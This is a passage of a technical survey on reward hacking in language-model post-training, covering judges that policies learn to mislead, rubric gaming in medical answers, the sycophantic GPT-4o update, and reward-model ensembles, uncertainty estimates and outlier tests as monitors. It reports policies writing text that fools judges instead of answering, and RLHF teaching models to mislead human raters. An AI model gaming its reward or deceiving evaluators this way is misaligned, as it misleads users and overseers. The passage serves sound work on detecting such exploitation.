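*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious failure. The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while the reasoning judges wrote out an analysis first and had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

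The held-out comparison detected exploitation of the non-reasoning judges. The training judge's score climbed to the maximum for most policies, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores climbed to high levels, so the gold curve didn't reveal a problem. When the researchers read 100 responses from one of these policies, they found that it consistently failed to do what users had asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behavior, but the judge still gave the responses high scores.

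The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares two responses instead of scoring one. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Policies built on two other starting models did not do as well on the benchmark, so using reasoning judges doesn't always lead to this result. Newer evaluators than GPT-4.1 may also be harder to mislead. Still, a benchmark with its own prompts and judge is evidently not independent enough to be the only check.

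When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, the usual pattern returned, in which the reward rises but the gold score is poor. A plausible explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge also acquires its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the trained judge can also fool the gold judge.

Agreement on a fixed test set would not have revealed the risk. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 against the gold judge. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, whose policies the gold judge did catch exploiting it, scored 87.8. The gold judge's score during training was more suggestive, since it rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A late acceleration like this is a good reason to read some responses before trusting the gain.

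### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

Even a perfectly accurate gold evaluator can miss exploitation if it grades against the same rubric as the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on their medical run with the strong judge. That run had shown no sign of exploitation when they compared the judge with the panel. They had the panel of three models compare the final checkpoint's answers to 500 prompts with the starting policy's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the final checkpoint on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

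The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The table gives the change from the starting policy to the final checkpoint, on the researchers' own medical prompts and on HealthBench.

| Dimension | Change on medical prompts | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
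| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The same models made both comparisons, so a difference in the evaluators' ability cannot explain the reversal. A more plausible cause is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including content, with 49.4% on specific statements the answer had to make and 17.9% on lists of items. During training, the weighted share of these inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about correctness and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

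Meanwhile, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For a given prompt, answers that satisfied more inclusion criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy apparently made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

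An independent benchmark can also miss the decline. The policy's HealthBench score rose during this run, but the rubric-free judges rated its answers to the same conversations slightly worse overall. HealthBench gives 76.1% of its weight to including content, so it can miss some of the same problems as the training rubrics.

A stronger training judge reduces the damage. In medicine it cut the fall in overall quality by more than half compared with the weak judge, and in science it cut the fall from 1.65 points to 0.31. But even in science, the final checkpoint won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons with its starting policy.

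The rubric-free verdict may partly reflect the wording of the question, which favored short answers. Conciseness was one of the five dimensions, and judges had to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They scored factual correctness by the number of errors, regardless of how many claims an answer made. Five false statements are probably worse for a patient than two, however many true ones come with them. But a developer who valued thoroughness more could word the question differently and get a smaller reversal than 78.4%.

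*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some independent support. Its trained medical policy answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the physicians' score, so length alone does not explain the damage. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained medical policy in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 93.6%.

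In science, however, the same two judges preferred the untrained policy in 1.2% and 90.3% of pairs. A developer using only one of them would have reached a confident conclusion, and using the other would have led to the opposite one. In the writing domain, both almost always preferred the trained policy, so rubric-free judges do not simply favor untrained models.

### The limits of model and human references

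Reference panels can still be useful. On individual criteria, the members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched experts about as well as human graders match one another, and the panel's unanimous rejections matched expert judgments about equally well.

In mathematics, where solutions can be checked against an answer key, a good gold model can be a reasonable substitute for the key. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured over-optimization for 14 reward models, once against a gold reward model and once against the answer key. They checked how well 16 kinds of test set predicted each measure. The best kind explained 88% of the variation in the gold-model measure and 94% in the answer-key measure, and the worst explained almost none of either. But they only selected the best of 1,024 solutions, which is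 much milder pressure than a long training run in which the policy can search for the gold model's weaknesses.

Human raters are an imperfect reference too. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess model-written legal documents at three intended levels of quality. In direct comparisons, the lawyers picked the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers ran 300 more comparisons with the lengths reversed. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of this may be legitimate, because careful legal work often takes more words. Model judges also tend to favor longer answers. On one set of medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings.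 The strength of this tendency varies, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest preference for length in human preference data.

Training can also make a policy's answers harder for people to judge correctly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points on a question-answering task and 14.3 on programming, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators made more errors judging the policy's answers after it was trained, so a human gold score would have risen along with the reward.

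OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar failure in a commercial product, an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Before launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, using these ratings among other measures, and the results looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The user test was a poor check on the reward because both favored agreeable answers.

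### Auditing the gold evaluator

A small human audit is most useful on criteria that both the judge and the gold evaluator accept, because the overclaim fraction already captures their disagreements but misses the errors they share. Suppose experts check 100 of these criteria, each from a different answer, and reject 12. The shared error rate is then about 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 20%. The developer should run the same audit at step 0, because a 12% error rate is much more worrying if it has risen from 2% than if it was 12% all along. With 100 verdicts at each checkpoint, the audit has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 25%.

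The experts should also read a few dozen complete answers without the rubric. Checking criteria one at a time would not reveal that the advice to see a doctor comes 2,000 characters into the reply. In Liu and colleagues' study, reading whole answers also exposed the failure that the gold judge and a benchmark had both missed.

Direct comparisons are a quick way to add a question that doesn't use a rubric. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two documents and 4.7 minutes to score one against a rubric, so 100 comparisons would take about three hours. Comparisons recovered the intended order of quality much better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for the rubrics. Part of that advantage came from document length, so at least some pairs should have similar lengths.

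Model judges can answer the same question more often. Every few checkpoints, they can compare the policy's answers with those from step 0, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer. If the rubric score keeps rising while the rubric-free win rate falls, the rubric is probably missing something. Because two judges disagreed so completely about science, it is worth using at least two and trying a second wording of the question that does not mention length.

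The gold evaluator should come from a different model family than the training judge and use its own grading prompt. It should not have supplied the judge's training labels or reasoning. Weaker models can add some independence. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier and smaller open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote of the best three frontier judges. Using the weaker judges' dissent to choose answers for human review therefore makes more sense than giving them an equal vote.

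The choice of test answers also affects how well a test of an evaluator predicts over-optimization. Kim and colleagues found that results on a test set of human-written correct solutions and one model's wrong ones explained only about 3% of the variation in over-optimization, partly because the two kinds of solution differed greatly in length. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the correct solutions and drew the wrong ones from many models, the figure was 82%. An audit of a gold evaluator should include answers from several checkpoints, especially late ones, and the good and bad answers should be similar in length.

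Finally, gold scores on the held-out prompts become less reliable as developers reuse the prompts, even if the policy never trains on them. Developers choose checkpoints and training settings by gold score, and each choice favors whatever the gold evaluator overrates. It also favors runs that scored well by chance. If a developer compares 20 equally good runs and each gold score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average.

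One remedy is to replace part of the held-out set regularly and keep a sealed portion for final decisions. At each replacement, the gold evaluator should score the same checkpoint on the old and new prompts, so that a change in prompt difficulty is not mistaken for a change in the policy. However, replacing prompts cannot correct the evaluator's errors. Liu and colleagues' policy misled its gold judge on prompts the policy had never seen, so more new prompts would probably have given the same result.

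## Disagreement and uncertainty among reward models

A gold evaluator is expensive and can share the training judge's mistakes. A cheaper method is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the same preferences and compare their scores. If the models score a response very differently, some of them must be wrong about it, and the developer learns this without collecting new judgments.

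### Why the scores agree near the data and diverge away from it

Training determines a reward model's scores only for the kinds of response in the preference data. Suppose each reward model scores an answer by adding *a* times its length to *b* times its number of citations. In the data, answers run from 50 to 150 words, people slightly prefer the longer ones, and almost no answer has a citation. Every reward model then learns nearly the same positive *a*, because any other value would raise the loss on thousands of comparisons. But *b* barely affects the loss, so it stays close to its random starting value, which differs between models.

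These reward models agree on answers like those in the data but give very different scores to an answer with ten citations. They largely agree on a 1,000-word answer, even if the extra words are padding, because they all extend the same trend. Disagreement therefore reveals features that the data didn't determine how to score, but not misleading trends that every model learned.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that large reward models diverge in a similar way. They pretrained five language models on general text, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out data of the same kind, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or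 less. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different responses highest more than half the time, on both summarization and dialogue.

The researchers also trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. Every 2,000 steps, they had pairs of reward models rank five summaries of each post. The average rank correlation between the paired models fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

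Pairs of reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed less than pairs that shared one. Changing only the fine-tuning seed takes little compute, but every model in the ensemble then starts with the same representation of text. If that representation barely distinguishes a real citation from an invented one, all the models will probably confuse them. Changing the pretraining seed as well makes the models more varied, but it requires pretraining several language models. A developer who can't afford that could start from published models made by different organizations, although many of those learned from similar text.

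### Combining the scores

Let r_1 to r_k be the scores that k reward models give a response. Their mean and standard deviation are

m = (1/k) · sum of r_i

s = √[ (1/k) · sum of (r_i − m)² ]

The mean m can itself serve as the training reward. Two more cautious rewards are

Worst-case reward = the lowest r_i

Variance-penalized reward = m − λ · s²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One member that greatly overrates a response can pull up the mean. The worst-case reward is too high only if every member overrates the response, but a single member that underrates a good response lowers its reward too.

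Reward models' scores need a common zero point before their standard deviation can measure disagreement. Each model's zero point is arbitrary, so for a given prompt, one model might add 3 to every answer's score while another subtracts 2. The standard deviation would then be large even if the models ranked all the answers identically. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small multiple of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair toward opposite sides of zero.

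For monitoring, the developer can avoid retraining by taking each reward model's score for the current policy's answer and subtracting its score for the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. This cancels any constant the model adds for that prompt. The models may also use different scales, so it helps to divide each model's scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of responses.

### Five reward models and two exploits

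Suppose five reward models score three answers to a medical question by their gain over the starting policy's answer, with hypothetical scores and λ set to 0.5. The first answer is careful and deserves a gain of 1.5. The second supports its advice with fabricated citations, and the third pads its advice into a long bulleted list. Neither is better than the starting policy's answer, so each deserves 0.

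| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.2, 1.8 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Invented citations | 3.0, 0.4, 2.6, −0.5, 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.32 | −0.5 | 0.43 |
| Padded list | 2.3, 2.5, 2.4, 2.2, 2.6 | 2.40 | 0.14 | 2.2 | 2.39 |

If the developer trained on the first reward model alone, the answer with invented citations would receive a reward of 3.0 and the careful answer 1.4. All three ensemble rewards are higher for the careful answer. An alarm set to trigger when the standard deviation exceeds 0.5 would also flag the answer with invented citations.

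None of these defenses works against the padded list. Its five scores are even closer together than the careful answer's, so the alarm doesn't go off, and it earns the highest reward under every rule. Training would push the policy toward padded lists while the ensemble's disagreement fell.

A better formula for disagreement would not solve this. Five scores near 2.4 could come from an excellent answer that the models score correctly or from a worthless answer that they all overrate by 2.4. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that the reward's error is bounded by a function of the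 uncertainty, which is not true for the padded list.

Afrin and Shihab also show how disagreement and reliability are related. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², any two errors have correlation ρ, and the members have the same zero point. The variance of the mean's error is then σ² / n_eff, where n_eff is the effective number of judges from the previous section. For disagreement, the formula is

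Expected value of s² = σ² · (k − 1)(1 − ρ) / k

The error variance of the ensemble's mean and the expected variance among its members' scores, s², add up to σ², the error variance of each member. With five members and σ² = 1, independent errors give the mean an error variance of 0.20 and an expected s² of 0.80. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the mean's error variance rises to 0.84 and the expected s² falls to 0.16. For a given σ², then, the mean is less reliable when the members' scores are expected to agree more closely.

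Averaging the scores of several reward models leaves some error, and selecting the highest-scoring response makes it worse. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any constant offset, the winning score among K candidates overstates the response's quality by at most √(2v · log K) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the mean score. The proof assumes that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. With 32 candidates, the limit is 1.2 when v = 0.20 and 2.4 when v = 0.84.

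In tests with real reward models from several families, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. This figure may be slightly too low, because the tests measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all four models share.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained five much smaller reward models on its labels, each with a different fine-tuning seed. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

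In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. Optimizing the worst-case or variance-penalized reward caused no over-optimization, but optimizing the plain mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two rewards reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

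Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles, using real human preferences. When a single reward model selected Reddit summaries in best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting policy's summary in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and to 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score fell late in training most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles that varied the pretraining seed. Evaluation by a separate judge that had not learned from the preference data showed more exploitation than evaluation by the larger reward model.

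The researchers then examined five habits that survived the use of ensembles:

- In dialogue, about half of the trained policy's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled.
- Training for factual accuracy made news summaries much shorter.
- The news summaries also left out more numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong.

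Policies trained against individual reward models in the ensemble picked up the same habits, so averaging the models did not remove the incentive for them. Some of these habits exaggerated a trend in the preference data, where the preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a developer can't find every shared error by looking for differences between the two groups.

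The two studies' labels may explain part of the difference. Random flips add noise without favoring any style, but human preferences can contain consistent tendencies that every ensemble member learns. Coste and colleagues also used the same separate reward model to supply the labels and judge the results. Their result shows that an ensemble can recover that model's preferences, which is easier than recovering what people want.

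### Cheaper estimates

An ensemble of five full reward models multiplies the cost of scoring by five. Several methods estimate uncertainty from a single model.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the reward model's last-layer embedding, the list of numbers e that the model computes just before the score. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers. The method has three steps:

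1. Run every response in the preference data through the reward model and save its embedding.
2. Compute the matrix M = λI + sum of e·eᵀ over those responses, where I is the identity matrix and λ a small constant, and invert it once.
3. For each new response, compute U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where b is a constant.

The uncertainty U is small when the preference data contain many embeddings that point in the same direction as the new one. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, b = 1, and M is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 4, so the data cover the first direction well and the second poorly. An embedding of (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and (0, 1) has 0.5. An embedding of (4, 0) is much farther from the origin, but its uncertainty is only 0.4 because it lies in the well-covered direction. If that direction represents length, a very long answer can have a lower uncertainty than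 a short one with an unfamiliar feature, so this method can miss the same exploits as an ensemble.

With 4,096 numbers per embedding, step 3 adds about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than the reward model needs to process the response. The theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network, so U is more useful for comparing responses than as a literal error bar.

A reward model can also output a distribution instead of a single score. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) have the model output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. To estimate the probability that response a beats response b, they draw many values from a normal distribution with mean μ_a − μ_b and variance σ_a² + σ_b², apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each, and average the results. The model trains on ordinary comparisons.

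A reward model that predicts a distribution over scores learns the standard deviations without any labels for them. Suppose it scores the chosen response 2 points below the rejected one. If the standard deviation of the difference is zero, the model assigns the correct choice a probability of 12%, for a loss of 2.13. If the standard deviation is 3, the probability rises to 28% and the loss falls to 1.27. When the model instead scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the same increase in standard deviation lowers the probability from 88% to 72%. Training therefore widens the distributions on comparisons the model gets wrong and narrows them on those it gets right.

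Sun and colleagues don't use σ directly as the uncertainty. They calculate how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses:

Overlap = √[2σ_1σ_2 / (σ_1² + σ_2²)] · exp[ −(μ_1 − μ_2)² / (4(σ_1² + σ_2²)) ]

A response's uncertainty is the average overlap between its score distribution and those of the other responses. This worked better as a penalty than the standard deviation σ, but it is awkward for monitoring because a response that scores far above all the others counts as unusually certain, even though an extreme score can be a sign of exploitation. For two distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 if their means are equal and 0.14 if their means are 4 apart.

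A distribution also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. People may disagree about which answer is better, and more data would not change that. The reward model may also have seen too few similar answers, and only this second kind of uncertainty suggests that the policy has moved away from the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of each range from errors on held-out data and guarantees how often the range contains the right value. Standard guarantees of this type require new responses to resemble the held-out ones, which becomes less true as the policy trains.

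Monte Carlo dropout scores a response several times while randomly switching off a small part of the network. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used four passes and found that running them and processing the scores lengthened training by about 15%. The spread of the scores is only a rough estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, because most reward models are trained without dropout.

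None of these methods is clearly the best. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of lightweight adapters, dropout, and a last-layer method similar to Zhang and colleagues'. The ranking changed with the dataset and the size of the model. The starting model mattered more, especially for methods that leave most of its parameters fixed. Those methods did much better when the starting model had already been trained on millions of preference pairs. The comparison used fixed test data, so it doesn't show which method would react best to a changing policy.

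### Does penalizing uncertainty improve the policy?

Penalizing uncertainty often improves the policy, although the size of the gain varies and some of it comes from other parts of the method. Zhang and colleagues subtracted their last-layer uncertainty from each response's reward and compared the resulting policy with one trained by ordinary PPO. GPT-4 and human judges preferred the penalized policy on 50% of Reddit summaries and the ordinary PPO policy on 30%. In dialogue, they preferred the penalized policy in 33.5% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO policy in 27%. The remaining comparisons in both tasks were ties.

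Applying caution to the policy's responses as a whole gave better results. The method finds the plausible set of last-layer weights for the reward model that scores the policy's average response lowest relative to some reference responses, then trains the policy to score better under those weights. On summaries, it beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18%. It beat a version of PPO that also used the reference responses by only 55% to 39%, so the references account for much of the gain.

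Sun and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4o's. The starting policy won 14.6% of comparisons. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1% at step 640. With the probabilistic model and an uncertainty penalty, it peaked at 54.7% at step 960. With ensembles of five reward models, it peaked at step 896, about 250 steps later than with the ordinary model, but the policy was not clearly better. The ensembles' best win rates were 47.0% with the mean reward, 47.8% with the variance-penalized reward and 50.3% with the worst-case reward. Making the penalty five times as strong kept the policy from learning reliably.

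In some settings, averaging rewards seems to provide most of an ensemble's benefit. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to mathematics problems. The ensemble chose slightly better answers than single models did, but neither the worst-case reward nor an uncertainty penalty clearly improved on the mean. The answers came from a small model that solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

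Viswanathan and colleagues use uncertainty to decide when two responses should get the same reward, rather than penalizing it. If the responses' scores are close relative to their uncertainty, the method gives both the same reward, so the policy can't gain from a meaningless difference. Compared with raw scores, the method improved the policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the rest. Averaging the four dropout scores alone did not make the reward model better at recognizing equally good answers.

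### Does rising disagreement warn of exploitation?

Penalizing disagreement among reward models can improve a policy even if disagreement would be a poor warning sign. To be a useful warning, disagreement has to rise before the gold score falls and stay low in runs where the policy isn't exploiting the reward model. Few studies have tested this directly, and the main experiments don't report how many steps of warning a developer would get or how many false alarms.

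When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the ensemble's mean, the variance among members rose to almost three times its starting value with clean labels and about two and a half times with noisy ones. They used this rise to explain why the penalty worked. The result is encouraging for detection, but they didn't set an alarm threshold or compare when the variance rose with when the gold score peaked.

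In the closest test, Zhang and colleagues saved a policy's responses every 10 steps of PPO and computed the proxy reward, the gold score and three measures of uncertainty. On both dialogue and summaries, the last-layer uncertainty generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. On summaries, the uncertainty from an ensemble of three reward models with 3 billion parameters each did not rise steadily with the gap, and enlarging the ensemble to five did not help. A developer who monitored such an ensemble during training could therefore have missed the widening gap.

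Even the successful measure needs a harder test. Uncertainty and the gap both tend to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, so they would be correlated even if uncertainty only reflected that distance. In that case, KL divergence might predict the gap just as well. A more convincing experiment would include healthy runs in which the policy moved equally far and check whether uncertainty rose less in those.

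The reward models in an ensemble also don't always disagree more on unfamiliar text. Sun and colleagues tested a five-member ensemble on general chat and on five specialized datasets in mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. Its average disagreement was about the same on all of them, while the probabilistic model's uncertainty was higher on the specialized data. According to Afrin and Shihab, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

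Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on preference pairs, using three strengths of a setting that keeps it close to its starting point. They then trained each version against an ensemble of three reward models and checked its accuracy on mathematics problems. The most conservative version had the highest average disagreement among the reward models (2.09, compared with 1.80 for the least conservative) and the most exploitation by the paper's measure (145.8, compared with 31.1), even though its responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. If this holds up, keeping a policy close to familiar responses doesn't guarantee that reward models will agree.

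The evidence for it is weak, however. With only three settings, the predicted order would appear by chance one time in six. The measure divides each score by its starting value, and one run swung to about −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero. The gap was also negative most of the time. By the paper's definition, this means that the proxy had risen less than true accuracy, but the paper interprets it the other way. The proposed cause, a loss of variety in conservative policies, has little support because the policies from all three settings had nearly the same entropy before the second stage. The paper describes the correlation between disagreement and the gap only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest", so readers can't tell how useful disagreement would have been as a warning.

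### Using an ensemble as a monitor

Penalizing disagreement during training makes it less useful for detecting exploitation. In Coste and colleagues' noisy-label runs, variance rose by only about 20% under the variance-penalized reward. This small increase partly reflected less exploitation of the ensemble, but a penalty also steers the policy toward errors that all the members share, which disagreement can't reveal.

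It is safer to train on one reward model and keep the others for monitoring. The useful signal is then the gap between the training model's score and the average of the others. In the example, the training model gives the invented citations 3.0 and the other four average 0.9, a gap of 2.1. The gap for the padded list is −0.1. Bai and colleagues used a similar design in 2022, with two reward models trained on separate halves of the preference data. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, both models' scores rose during that training, but a gap opened as the policy moved further from its starting point. Where possible, the monitoring models should have different pretraining from the training model. In best-of-n tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the model picking the responses also overrated its picks.

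Average disagreement over all prompts can hide an exploit that affects only some of them. If 10% of answers have a standard deviation of 1.32 and the rest have 0.20, the average is 0.31, which is below the example's threshold of 0.5. The developer should also plot the share of answers above the threshold and read the answers with the highest disagreement, some of which will be good but unfamiliar.

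Low disagreement shouldn't delay a scheduled gold evaluation, because reward models that share an error also agree with each other. Measures of how unusual a response is, or how much its score changes after small edits, can catch some of what an ensemble misses. Before relying on an ensemble, a developer can test it on checkpoints from earlier runs by scoring their responses with both the ensemble and the gold evaluator. This would show how many steps before the gold score's peak a disagreement alarm would have gone off, and how often it would have gone off in runs where the gold score never fell.

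## Outlier tests, perturbation tests and the policy's own probabilities

When all the reward models in an ensemble overrate the same padded list, their scores agree, so checking for disagreement doesn't reveal the exploit. A developer can also check for responses that look unusual inside a reward model, scores that change after a harmless edit, and shifts in the policy's own probabilities, or train a classifier on examples of exploits. None of these methods requires new gold scores during training, but each relies on assumptions that can fail.

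### Outliers in a compressed reward model

A reward model represents a response as a list of thousands of numbers just before scoring it, and many of those numbers have little to do with the response's quality. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built InfoRM, a reward model that first compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers. For each of these numbers, a language model outputs a mean and a standard deviation. InfoRM draws a value from each of these distributions, and a small network converts the values into a reward.

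Training maximizes this quantity over the preference pairs:

log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β · [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)]

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. Each KL term measures how far the distributions for one response are from a standard normal, which is the same for every response. The model is therefore penalized for storing information about a response, so it keeps mainly what helps it predict preferences. This technique, called an *information bottleneck*, doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. With Llama3-8B as the base, InfoRM and an ordinary reward model were about equally accurate on held-out helpfulness comparisons, and InfoRM did slightly better on the RewardBench benchmark (71.2% against 68.9%).

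The outlier test has four steps:

1. Compute the representations s of many responses from the starting policy, then their mean m and covariance matrix C.
2. For each response from the current policy, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance D² = (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m).
3. Compare D² with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as s has numbers. If the starting policy's representations follow a normal distribution, this gives the probability p that an ordinary response would be at least as far from the mean.
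4. Flag the response if p is below 0.01. The share of flagged responses measures how severe the exploitation is.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the mean in standard deviations, accounting for correlations. Suppose s has two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response 2 units from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it differs only in the first number and 4 if it differs only in the second, but its straight-line distance is 2 in both cases. With two numbers, the 1% threshold is 3.03, so the test flags the response only if it differs in the second number. In a comparison on one policy, Miao and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated exploits from other responses, while straight-line and cosine distances did not.

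Suppose the current policy writes 500 responses and the test flags 15. If the responses hadn't changed, a 1% threshold would flag about 5, and the probability of 15 or more flags would be about 1 in 5,000. The responses have therefore almost certainly changed. The 10 extra flags suggest that about 2% of responses have become unusual, and roughly a third of the flagged ones are probably ordinary. The test doesn't show which ones, but someone can read all 15 in a few minutes.

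That calculation assumes that the threshold flags 1% of healthy responses. Miao and colleagues discarded starting responses that lay far from the rest, to bring the distribution closer to normal. This makes the starting policy look less varied than it is, so the test may flag more than 1% of its responses.

Too few starting responses can cause much worse errors. With 128 numbers per response, the threshold for D² is 168. If the developer estimates the covariance matrix from 500 responses, new responses from the same unchanged policy will have a median D² of about 171, so the test will flag more than half of them. With 10,000 responses, it will flag about 1.4%. The simplest precaution is to set aside a few thousand extra starting responses and use the distance that 1% of them exceed as the threshold. If the theoretical threshold flags 3% of healthy responses, a healthy policy will produce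 15 flags in 500 responses on average.

The evidence for the method comes from 15 datasets and four policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Responses that GPT-4 labeled as exploits were consistently further from the starting policy's responses than the others were. When the policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of responses the method flagged stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training based on this rise gave a better policy, according to GPT-4, than training to the end or adding a KL penalty. Most of this evidence is in plots, which make it hard to tell how many steps of warning the method gave or how many of its flags were wrong.

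The labels also made the task easier. Miao and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to look for severe repetition, needlessly cautious refusals, and off-topic answers, all of which make a response obviously unusual. A fluent, relevant answer that contains a false claim fits none of these descriptions, so the experiments don't show whether the outlier test would catch it. GPT-4 also judged the quality of the policies, so the win rates are not an independent check on its labels.

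A standard reward model's outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploits, so a developer can't simply apply the test to an existing reward model. However, the policy doesn't have to train against InfoRM. The researchers used InfoRM to examine policies trained against ordinary reward models, and a developer could likewise train InfoRM on the same preferences as the ordinary reward model and use it only as a monitor. Checking each response then takes one pass through InfoRM, plus a negligible amount of computation for the distance (about 16,000 multiplications).

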